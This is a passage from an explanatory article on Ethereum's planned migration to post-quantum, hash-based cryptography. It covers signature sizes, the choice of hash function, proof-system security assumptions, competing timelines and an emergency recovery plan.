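SPHINCS+, which NIST standardised as SLH-DSA, solves this by using a tree of trees so large that the signer can choose a position at random. *SPHINCS minus* explains that each key at the bottom can safely sign a few messages, so an occasional repeat does no harm. But the smallest signature in NIST's 2024 standard is 7,856 bytes, compared with 65 for an Ethereum ECDSA signature, and Coratger and colleagues estimate that checking SPHINCS+ takes about ten times as many hashes as checking XMSS.

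EIP-8141, a proposed change to Ethereum's rules, would let each account choose how the network checks its signatures. According to *A more secure Ethereum*, users could switch to a quantum-safe scheme without waiting for everyone else. A separate proposal, EIP-8288, would combine many account signatures and proofs to save space. *Ethereum's Quantum-Safe Privacy Push Faces Scaling Costs* (Brooks, 2026) reports high proving costs and disagreement over which scheme to use.

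Lattices may still have a place on Ethereum because account owners can choose their signature scheme. Two of the three account schemes that the post-quantum team was evaluating in early 2026, Falcon and Dilithium, are lattice-based. Falcon's smallest standard signature is about 670 bytes, less than a tenth the size of SLH-DSA's. If cryptographers found a weakness in Falcon, account owners could switch to another scheme. Validators all have to use the same scheme, which the team says must be "far more stable".

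EIP-8141 would leave a gap in smart contracts that check signatures themselves. Many use ecrecover, a built-in operation that works out which address made an ECDSA signature. For example, some token contracts let an owner approve a payment by signing a message instead of sending a transaction. Even if the owner switched their account to a hash-based signature, the token contract would still accept a signature from the old ECDSA key. A thief who computed that key could approve a payment to themselves.

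Developers can't update many of these contracts. Changing ecrecover would affect all of them at once, and developers were discussing such a change on Ethereum Research in November.

### Data commitments

A Merkle root can also replace a KZG commitment, but not on its own. Before a rollup's data goes out to the network, software extends it so that computers can rebuild all of it from any half of the extended data. If the data is the numbers 3 and 5, for example, the software adds 7 and 9, the next values on the same straight line. Any two of the four numbers are then enough to recover the line. Real data needs a more complicated curve, but the principle is the same.

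A KZG commitment ties its author to a single curve, so all the pieces must fit together, whereas a Merkle root only ties its author to a list. A dishonest author could make a Merkle root for the list 3, 5, 8, 1. Every piece would match the root, but different pairs of pieces would give different lines. A hash-based replacement therefore also needs a proof that the whole list lies on one curve.

The official guide's April 2026 account of this work still listed both hash-based and lattice-based commitments as candidates. By November the foundation's plan was hash-based.

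| Use | Size today | Size with hash-based cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Validator signature | 96 bytes | 3,112 bytes in the June 2026 design |
| Merged validator signatures | 96 bytes | 128 to 350 KiB |
| Account signature | 65 bytes | 7,856 bytes for the smallest in NIST's 2024 standard |
| Data commitment | 48 bytes | 32-byte root, plus a proof whose size is undecided |

### Why not lattices?

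NIST chose lattices partly because the internet needs more than signatures. When a browser connects to a website, they must agree on a secret key over a public network, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently and securely with hash functions alone. Ryan notes that most browsers and web servers now support ML-KEM, the lattice-based standard for key agreement, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage. Ethereum's core protocol mainly needs signatures, commitments and proofs, all of which hash functions can provide, so it can avoid lattices by accepting larger signatures and proofs.

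AI has already found a flaw in one lattice-based signature scheme, HAWK. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude could find mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms as well as errors in their implementations, and one result was a new way to recover HAWK keys. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme of the nine candidates NIST advanced to the third round of a signature competition in May. Claude did most of the research itself, while people chose the direction and checked the results.

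The flaw does not necessarily affect the lattice standards. Cryptography Engineering (2026) notes that HAWK was only a proposal and rests on the module-LIP problem, while ML-DSA and Falcon rest on other problems. But HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review, so the result supports the foundation's concern about structure that humans have not fully explored.

In early December, a thread on Ethereum Research made optimistic predictions about fully homomorphic encryption "given recent lattice news". Its title does not specify the news, but the timing suggests Anthropic's papers of 30 November, which include an impractical quantum attack on structured lattices.

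According to CIRG, other findings in the papers strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating patterns that the new attack exploits. But unstructured lattices are less efficient, so Ethereum would lose much of the advantage of lattices if it moved to them.

CIRG expects the structured-lattice attack to improve soon but does not know whether the improvements will threaten real systems. It still recommends adopting the NIST standards, preferably at their highest security levels. That advice is reasonable for organisations that need ML-KEM, but a network that can avoid structured lattices has less reason to accept the uncertainty.

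In October, Vitalik Buterin supported the hash-based plan while leaving open the possibility of using lattices later, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan* (2026). By 6 December he was saying that developers had reworked the roadmap towards hashes, Halvorsen reports.

### Why Keccak-256 instead of Poseidon?

Some hash functions have much more algebraic structure than others. Poseidon's designers built it for SNARKs, which represent a computation as additions and multiplications in a finite field. Its main scrambling step cubes a number, which takes two multiplications. Keccak moves and combines individual bits, and proof software has to translate those operations into arithmetic. Poseidon therefore takes much less computation to prove, but its simple arithmetic also gives attackers simpler equations to work with.

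In June, Coratger and colleagues wrote that new attacks on algebraic hash functions were making them reconsider Poseidon2, a later version of the Poseidon hash function. On 1 August the foundation paused a prize for attacks on Poseidon, which had a $992,000 budget. Twelve days later Justin Drake said the foundation was abandoning Poseidon for Ethereum's base network after spending eight years and at least $10 million on it, according to *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (2026).

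Nobody had published a practical break of Poseidon at its recommended strength. Researchers had claimed successes only against weakened versions, which the foundation had set as challenges. Developers disagreed about the danger. At the end of August, Ethereum Research had one active thread titled "Poseidon hash for Ethereum is NOT secure!" and another titled "Poseidon2b is secure!"

For the November recommendation, the foundation's researchers compared Keccak-256 with Poseidon, BLAKE2, BLAKE3 and SHA2-256. They wanted "the largest public body of cryptanalysis" and a wide safety margin, Danga reports. Ethereum already uses Keccak for addresses and its record of balances, and validators' software already uses SHA2-256. Choosing Keccak meant client teams would not have to add and maintain a third general-purpose hash function.

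BLAKE3 was the fastest alternative that Danga gives figures for, at about 2.2 million operations a second on a 16-processor machine. The researchers rejected it because it has received little cryptanalysis and uses only seven rounds of scrambling, compared with ten or twelve in its predecessors.

AI makes spare rounds more valuable. The July announcement about HAWK also included an attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, a widely used cipher. Like hash functions, AES gets its strength from repeated scrambling. The attack needs an impractical amount of data and does not break the full cipher. A design with few spare rounds would have less protection if AI models learned to attack several more rounds.

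Keccak's disadvantage is that it is slower to prove. The researchers found that leanVM could prove more than 500,000 Keccak operations a second on their target hardware. A paper on a proof system called Flock reports about 30,000 Keccak operations a second on one processor core, compared with 42,000 for SHA-256 and 82,000 for BLAKE3, according to COIN360. At those rates, proving a Keccak operation takes about 2.7 times as long as proving a BLAKE3 operation.

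Ordinary hash functions now seem fast enough to prove. Checking a validator's signature takes very roughly 170 hashes, so 500,000 operations a second would cover about 3,000 signatures, not counting the work of combining proofs. Until recently, ordinary hash functions were so slow to prove that Poseidon looked necessary. Faster proof systems removed much of Poseidon's advantage in the same year that AI made its structure more worrying, and the foundation might have switched because of the faster proof systems alone.

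### The proofs also relied on unproven conjectures

The developers say hash-based signatures add no untested assumption, which is fair for the signatures themselves. But merging the signatures depends on a proof system, and many hash-based proof systems have relied on unproven mathematics.

These systems work by spot checks. Software records a computation as a long list of numbers with enough redundancy that one false step would spoil much of the list. It commits to the list with a Merkle tree, and the checker examines randomly chosen positions. If each check has a one-in-two chance of missing a false proof, the chance that 128 checks all miss it is 1 in 2^128.

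It is hard to know how often a check misses. Suppose mathematicians can prove that the chance is at most one in two, but believe it is one in four. Designers who trust the belief need only 64 checks for 128 bits of security, but the proven limit guarantees only 64 bits from those checks. Each check makes the proof larger, so designers had a strong incentive to use the more optimistic figure.

In 2025, researchers disproved some of these conjectures. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025), a post on the foundation's blog, warned that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80. Disproving a conjecture does not show anyone how to forge a proof, but it removes the justification for the higher figure.

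The foundation responded by asking proof-system teams to reach 128 bits of provable security, which doesn't depend on such conjectures, by the end of 2026. It also wanted proofs no larger than 300 KiB. These targets were for systems that prove whole Ethereum blocks, where a forger could create money from nothing. A forged leanVM proof could do similar damage by making the network accept votes that validators never cast.

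In their June design, Coratger and colleagues put leanVM at 123 bits of provable security, slightly below that standard. leanVM uses a newer proof system, WHIR, which helps keep proofs small without relying on the old conjectures. The foundation says its research will continue beyond 2027 (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks*, 2026).

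Even 128 bits of provable security would depend on the hash function being sound and the software following the design. That figure is also for attacks run on ordinary computers. Coratger and colleagues aimed for only about 64 bits against a quantum computer running Grover's algorithm. AES-128 also has a nominal 64 bits against such an attack, but NIST still uses AES-128 as the benchmark for its lowest post-quantum security level because of the algorithm's practical limits.

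## How fast can Ethereum migrate, and what does haste cost?

Ethereum has no agreed date for finishing its migration. The Ethereum Foundation is aiming for December 2029, its researcher Justin Drake hopes for December 2028, and Ethlabs has proposed finishing the most urgent parts in 2027. The client teams have not committed to any of these dates. Finishing earlier would shorten the period in which an attack on elliptic curves could do damage, but would leave less time to test the replacement.

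### Who set each date

| Date | Who holds it | Status | What would be finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Ethlabs | Proposal | Post-quantum voting by validators, and a post-quantum option for every account |
| End of 2027 | The foundation, according to one December report | Unconfirmed | Unclear |
| December 2028 | Drake | Personal hope | The full post-quantum and post-AI transition |
| December 2029 | The foundation | Self-imposed target | Quantum resistance for accounts, validators and rollup data |

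The 2029 target is the best documented. The foundation's protocol staff published it in September, and on 25 November, two days after Wedderburn's post, Danga still described it as the internal deadline.

Drake gave his date on 3 November at Devcon. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s 2029 Quantum Target Is Separate From Drake’s Broader 2028 Hope* (2026) reports that he included work on threats from AI, which the foundation's target did not. He therefore hoped that more work would be finished a year earlier. Basis Desk's *Ethlabs Proposes Ethereum Post-Quantum Pivot for 2027* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that the foundation had moved its target to 2028. It probably confuses the target with Drake's hope, since Danga reported the 2029 date almost two weeks later.

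Ethlabs divides its plan, pqai27, into two stages. Ethereum would be "pqai-ready" in 2027, meaning that validators vote with post-quantum signatures and every user has a practical way to protect their account. The second stage, "pqai-scaled", would add capacity and is a stretch goal for later. The first stage is narrower than the foundation's target because it doesn't include rollup data, according to Basis Desk. Ethlabs could also reach it before most users had protected their accounts.

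The end-2027 date is the hardest to explain. *Is Ethereum Quantum Resistant?* (Daodu, 2026) attributes it to the foundation and calls it "a goal, not a deadline". Danga's report contradicts this, and EconoTimes reported on 2 December that the foundation's research would continue beyond 2027. Daodu may have mistaken Ethlabs' proposal for the foundation's policy.

The foundation does not appear to have changed its target after the BN254 warning on 6 December. Its next formal opportunity to do so is the January 2027 review. The December disclosures give its staff an obvious reason to reconsider the whole timetable then, as well as review progress in quantum hardware, but the staff could change only the foundation's own target.

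### Five upgrades in three years

The foundation's draft roadmap spreads the work over five hard forks after Glamsterdam, an upgrade that developers planned to release in December 2026. The first is Hegotá, and the others have the working names I*, J*, K* and L*. Ethereum would be fully post-quantum only after L*.

Releasing all five upgrades by December 2029 would require one every 7.2 months. Developers released four in the 39 months between the Merge in September 2022 and the end of 2025, or about one every ten months. Glamsterdam may also slip to May 2027, which would leave five fewer months for the upgrades that follow.

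| Milestone | Upgrades after Glamsterdam | Average gap if Glamsterdam ships in December 2026 | Average gap if it ships in May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum post-quantum version (J*) | 3 | 12 months | about 10 months |
| Full version, if developers reorder the roadmap (K*) | 4 | 9 months | about 8 months |
| Full version, in the present order (L*) | 5 | 7.2 months | 6.2 months |

Developers added the minimum version to the roadmap in August as a contingency. The Ethereum Foundation describes it as a temporary safeguard that would keep the network running through Q-day "with reduced guarantees". Validators could register post-quantum keys starting with I*. In J*, developers would add hash-based account transactions, new checks on rollup data and a basic post-quantum signal from validators, called a heartbeat.

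The minimum version doesn't include post-quantum signatures for validators' ordinary votes. Those votes give Ethereum economic finality, the assurance that nobody can reverse a settled block without losing a huge deposit. Without that assurance, an exchange might reasonably wait much longer before crediting a large payment. Researchers have not yet defined exactly which guarantees would be weaker.

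Drake's date looks very ambitious given this roadmap. Five upgrades between December 2026 and December 2028 would mean one every 4.8 months, about twice the recent pace. The foundation already assumes that work on several upgrades will overlap, but each release still needs its own final tests. To finish in 2027 or 2028, developers would almost certainly have to combine upgrades or remove features from them.

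### From a specification to a migrated network

A new signature scheme begins as research. Developers write a specification and a prototype, then test the prototype on a devnet, a small temporary network. In open meetings, client teams mark the change first as proposed, then as considered, and finally as scheduled for a particular upgrade. The foundation cautions that these labels don't replace evidence from working code, and developers may have to return to research if a devnet fails.

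Several client teams write the same change independently, and the network could split if their programs produce different results. Each validator runs one program for consensus and another for executing transactions, so with five programs of each type, developers would have 25 combinations to test. Once those tests succeed, the teams publish final versions and set an activation time, and operators around the world have to install the software before it arrives.

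The hard fork only makes the migration possible. Validators, many of which belong to staking pools that manage deposits for other people, then have to create and register new keys. They should register them while BLS is still secure. If the network uses a BLS signature to confirm who is registering a key, a thief who had broken BLS could register their own key in someone else's name.

For ordinary accounts, Hegotá would introduce Frames, the feature proposed in EIP-8141 that lets each account choose its signature scheme. Wallet makers would then have to offer a post-quantum scheme, and hardware wallet makers would have to fit it onto small, slow chips. *Migration Strategies for EOAs under the Quantum Threat*, a post on Ethereum's research forum about ordinary accounts, explains that a new scheme can affect transactions' size and cost, and sometimes how wallets derive addresses.

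Two other proposals for Hegotá would deal with smart contracts that still accept an owner's old ECDSA key through ecrecover. EIP-8298 would let an ordinary account become a full smart-contract account, and EIP-8151 would then make ecrecover reject that account's old key. The foundation expects both to ship but has not put them in its "must ship" category.

Finally, account owners have to act. Suppose 50 million accounts each need one transaction to switch, and the network can process a million of these a day on top of its normal traffic. The switch would take 50 days even if every owner were ready on the first day. In practice, some owners will wait for years, and others have died or lost their keys.

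### What money and AI can speed up

Spending more money can shorten the early steps. In September, the foundation said the work would need more cryptographers, developers, reviewers and testers than any previous series of upgrades. The foundation can hire some of them and pay client teams to hire others. With more people, teams could work on several upgrades at once, although new staff take time to learn a complicated protocol.

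The AI models that make the migration more urgent may also speed up parts of it, because they can help write specifications, client code and tests. EconoTimes reports that Barnabé Monnot linked Ethlabs' focus on pqai27 to AI progress on components relevant to its defences.

However, writing code faster would help only to a limited extent. The Ethereum Foundation learned from its work on Glamsterdam that testing capacity was the scarcest resource, that features became harder to manage as they interacted, and that the people promoting a change often underestimated its complexity. AI can run many more tests, but developers still have to agree on the correct result when a specification is ambiguous. Some faults also appear only after a network has run for weeks.

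Heavy use of AI could weaken one of Ethereum's main protections against bugs, which is that different teams write independent clients and tend to make different mistakes. If all the teams use the same model to write their signature checks, every client may contain the same mistake, and the clients would then agree on a wrong result. Ethlabs wants client diversity to be part of the defence against AI, so teams would be wise to use different models, or at least have people write the most sensitive checks separately.

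The later steps depend mostly on coordination. More funding wouldn't get thousands of independent operators to install an upgrade at once, or get a signature from an owner who has stopped following the news. A developer might write a new version of a lending contract in an afternoon, but its users may need weeks to review and vote on it. Clear instructions and good wallet software would speed this up, though probably less than AI speeds up coding.

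### What gives way

Ethlabs has offered to withdraw its quick slots proposal from Hegotá so that its staff can work on pqai27. Quick slots would shorten the 12-second interval between blocks, which would make payments quicker but would not protect anyone from a broken signature scheme.

The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because quick slots were not certain to ship. In September the foundation had rated them "on the bubble". Its researchers liked the idea, but the engineering teams responsible for delivering it gave it the lowest grade. The code change looks small, but developers would have to recheck the many applications and other parts of Ethereum that depend on slot length. The foundation had asked for a complete specification, a prototype and a study of the effects before it would consider a higher rating.

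The dispute over FOCIL is more serious. FOCIL lets several validators list transactions that the next block must include, which makes it harder for the few specialised companies that assemble most blocks to censor people. The foundation's teams unanimously rated it "must ship". They had promised in September that for features in that category "the schedule adjusts before the scope does", meaning they would delay Hegotá before they dropped FOCIL.

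Ethlabs wants the reverse and, according to Basis Desk, recommends scheduling FOCIL only if the 2027 target remains achievable. It cites the risk of delay and questions whether FOCIL will work with combined account signatures or with a post-quantum version of Ethereum's voting system. Without FOCIL, developers could also release Frames earlier.

Ethlabs has the better argument if the danger could arrive in 2027 or 2028, because Frames would give owners a way to leave ECDSA, while FOCIL addresses a different problem. But dropping FOCIL could hurt the migration. During a rushed move to new keys, people would urgently need their transactions included, and a company that could block them would have unusual power. The foundation also planned to release the two features together because private transactions were meant to use both. A reasonable compromise would be to build FOCIL but release Frames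 first if testing the two together falls behind.

The foundation is considering another swap, this time between the later upgrades K* and L*. Its roadmap has validators eventually checking a short proof of each block instead of repeating every transaction. Developers could move that requirement from K* to L* and bring post-quantum votes forward to K*. This would complete the migration one upgrade earlier but delay a feature meant largely to increase capacity.

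The foundation has also held back some post-quantum work. It rated a hash-based source of randomness for choosing validators only "on the bubble", because developers might have to redo it after finishing the full design. It gave a low rating to built-in support for ML-DSA, the lattice-based signature standard, calling it "premature standardization". These decisions delay individual pieces but reduce the risk of building something twice.

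### Are more reviewers and formal verification enough?

Wedderburn called the upgrade "harder than the Merge" and admitted that rushing makes bugs more likely. Before the Merge, Ethereum ran the new voting system alongside the old network for 21 months before relying on it. Ordinary holders did not have to do anything for that switch, but many will have to act this time.

The foundation's answer is a doubled protocol security team and formal verification of critical code. The larger team should help, but how much depends on the amount of new code it has to review. Suppose one team finds 70% of the serious bugs in a program. If a second team checks the same program and finds 70% of the bugs the first team missed, 9% remain. If the amount of code doubles and each team reviews half, 30% of twice as many bugs remain.

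These figures are illustrative, and two teams with similar training and tools would probably miss many of the same bugs. Still, they show why the foundation could double its staff and end up no safer. A stricter rule for when code is ready may matter more than the number of reviewers. For example, the client teams could refuse to set a hard fork date until the new signature code had run on a public test network for several months without a serious fault.

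Formal verification works best on the small, stable parts of the design. Signature checks and hash functions have precise rules, and a proof about them stays useful for years. A changing design is harder to verify because developers may have to rewrite a proof whenever they alter the specification. This year's switch from Poseidon to Keccak, for example, would have made proofs specific to Poseidon largely useless for the base network. Building before the specification settles could therefore weaken formal verification, which is supposed to make a faster migration acceptable.

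In September, the protocol staff listed formal verification in the lowest of their four priority tiers, as tooling to support longer-term research. They expected the work on proofs of whole blocks to produce verified components that the migration could reuse. If moving quickly now depends on verification, the foundation needs it ready before the first post-quantum upgrade, rather than as a by-product of later research.

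The foundation's September plan also guards against faulty cryptography. Developers can offer accounts a first post-quantum option relatively early, because owners could switch to another scheme if it proved faulty. Validators could not, so the staff wanted to harden validator cryptography thoroughly and release it as part of a complete design. That is sensible, but it conflicts with pqai27, whose 2027 target requires the riskiest part of the migration to be ready first.

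In a forum discussion of *How to hard-fork to save most users' funds in a quantum emergency* (Buterin, 2024), one participant recommended reducing the risk further with "hybrid" signatures, which combine an old scheme with a new one and are valid only if both parts are. An account that required both ECDSA and a hash-based signature would stay safe if the new code wrongly accepted forgeries, as long as ECDSA remained secure. If ECDSA were broken, the hash-based signature would still protect the account. Adding an ECDSA signature would barely increase the size of a hash-based one.

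The worst outcome of haste is that people leave a working signature scheme for a broken one. Hybrid signatures would make that much less likely, and would do so more directly than any of the foundation's measures. They would not prevent a bug that crashed clients or made them disagree.

### If a break comes first

Vitalik Buterin's post is about what to do if people start using quantum computers to steal money before Ethereum has migrated. His plan relies on the way most wallets create private keys. A wallet usually starts from a secret seed, which the owner can write down as a list of words, and applies a series of hash functions to get the key.

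Suppose the wallet for the toy account with private key 9 and public key (7, 6) produced 9 by hashing a seed. A thief who can break the curve can compute 9 from (7, 6), but to find the seed they would also have to reverse the hash function. (Many seeds would lead to 9 on so small a curve, but with a real key it is infeasible to find even one.) The owner is therefore still the only one who knows the seed.

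Buterin proposed an emergency hard fork with four parts:

1. Developers discard all blocks after the first one in which large-scale theft is clear.
2. They disable ordinary transactions, so stolen private keys stop working.
3. They add transactions for smart-contract accounts, if Ethereum does not have them already.
4. Each owner submits a STARK, a proof based on hash functions, that they know the secret from which the wallet derived the account's key. The proof also specifies a new way to control the account, and the network switches to it.

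The proof does not reveal the seed. To save space, software could combine proofs from many owners into one.

This recovery would also work against a classical attack, because it depends on the thief being unable to reverse a hash function, whether they computed the private key with a quantum computer or an ordinary one. It would fail only if the new mathematics also broke the hash functions, and in that case Ethereum's planned replacement would fail too.

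But a classical attack could be harder to contain than a quantum one. The first quantum computers able to break a key might need days or weeks for each one, which would limit the early thefts. If a classical method needed little computation, attackers could rent thousands of computers and empty many accounts within an hour. If it needed much more, thefts would be slow, as in the quantum case.

The attack would be hard to detect in both cases. A careful thief would take money from a few accounts at a time, and each theft would look like the result of a stolen password or a fake website. One participant in the discussion objected that nobody could tell a thief from the real owner. This is a good objection to the first step, because developers have to decide which blocks to discard, but it is less convincing against the last step, since only the real owner should be able to prove knowledge of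 the seed. Another participant suggested using machine learning to spot abnormal transfers, but a false alarm could freeze everyone's money on the network.

Discarding blocks would also hurt innocent people. If a thief sold stolen ether to an exchange and withdrew the dollars, erasing the sale would return the ether to the victim but leave the exchange with the loss. Ethereum normally finalises blocks within minutes, so developers who noticed a theft a day later would have to ask everyone to abandon thousands of blocks that the network had treated as permanent. The longer they took to notice, the harder it would be to get agreement.

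Some owners could not use the recovery. A few wallets take a private key directly from a random number generator, without a seed. Some institutions create a key in pieces on separate machines, so that no complete secret ever exists. Other people still have their private key but have lost the seed words that generated it. Buterin's title refers to saving "most users' funds", and the exceptions could include some very large accounts.

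His plan also covers only ordinary accounts. If BLS broke as well, validators would need a new signature scheme before the network could safely agree on a repaired ledger. Rollups keep their own records of who owns what, so each would need its own recovery. A forged SNARK on BN254 would be a different problem, because the thief would not have used anyone's private key.

Buterin wrote in 2024 that developers could start building the necessary software immediately. Hegotá should supply part of it, because Frames would let owners switch their accounts to new rules. The proof of the seed would need its own specification, and every client would have to check it the same way. If client teams wrote that code only after thefts had begun, they would face all the dangers of haste while ordinary payments were switched off. They could avoid much of this danger by building the recovery in 2027 and rehearsing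 it on a test network, whichever date they choose for the main migration.
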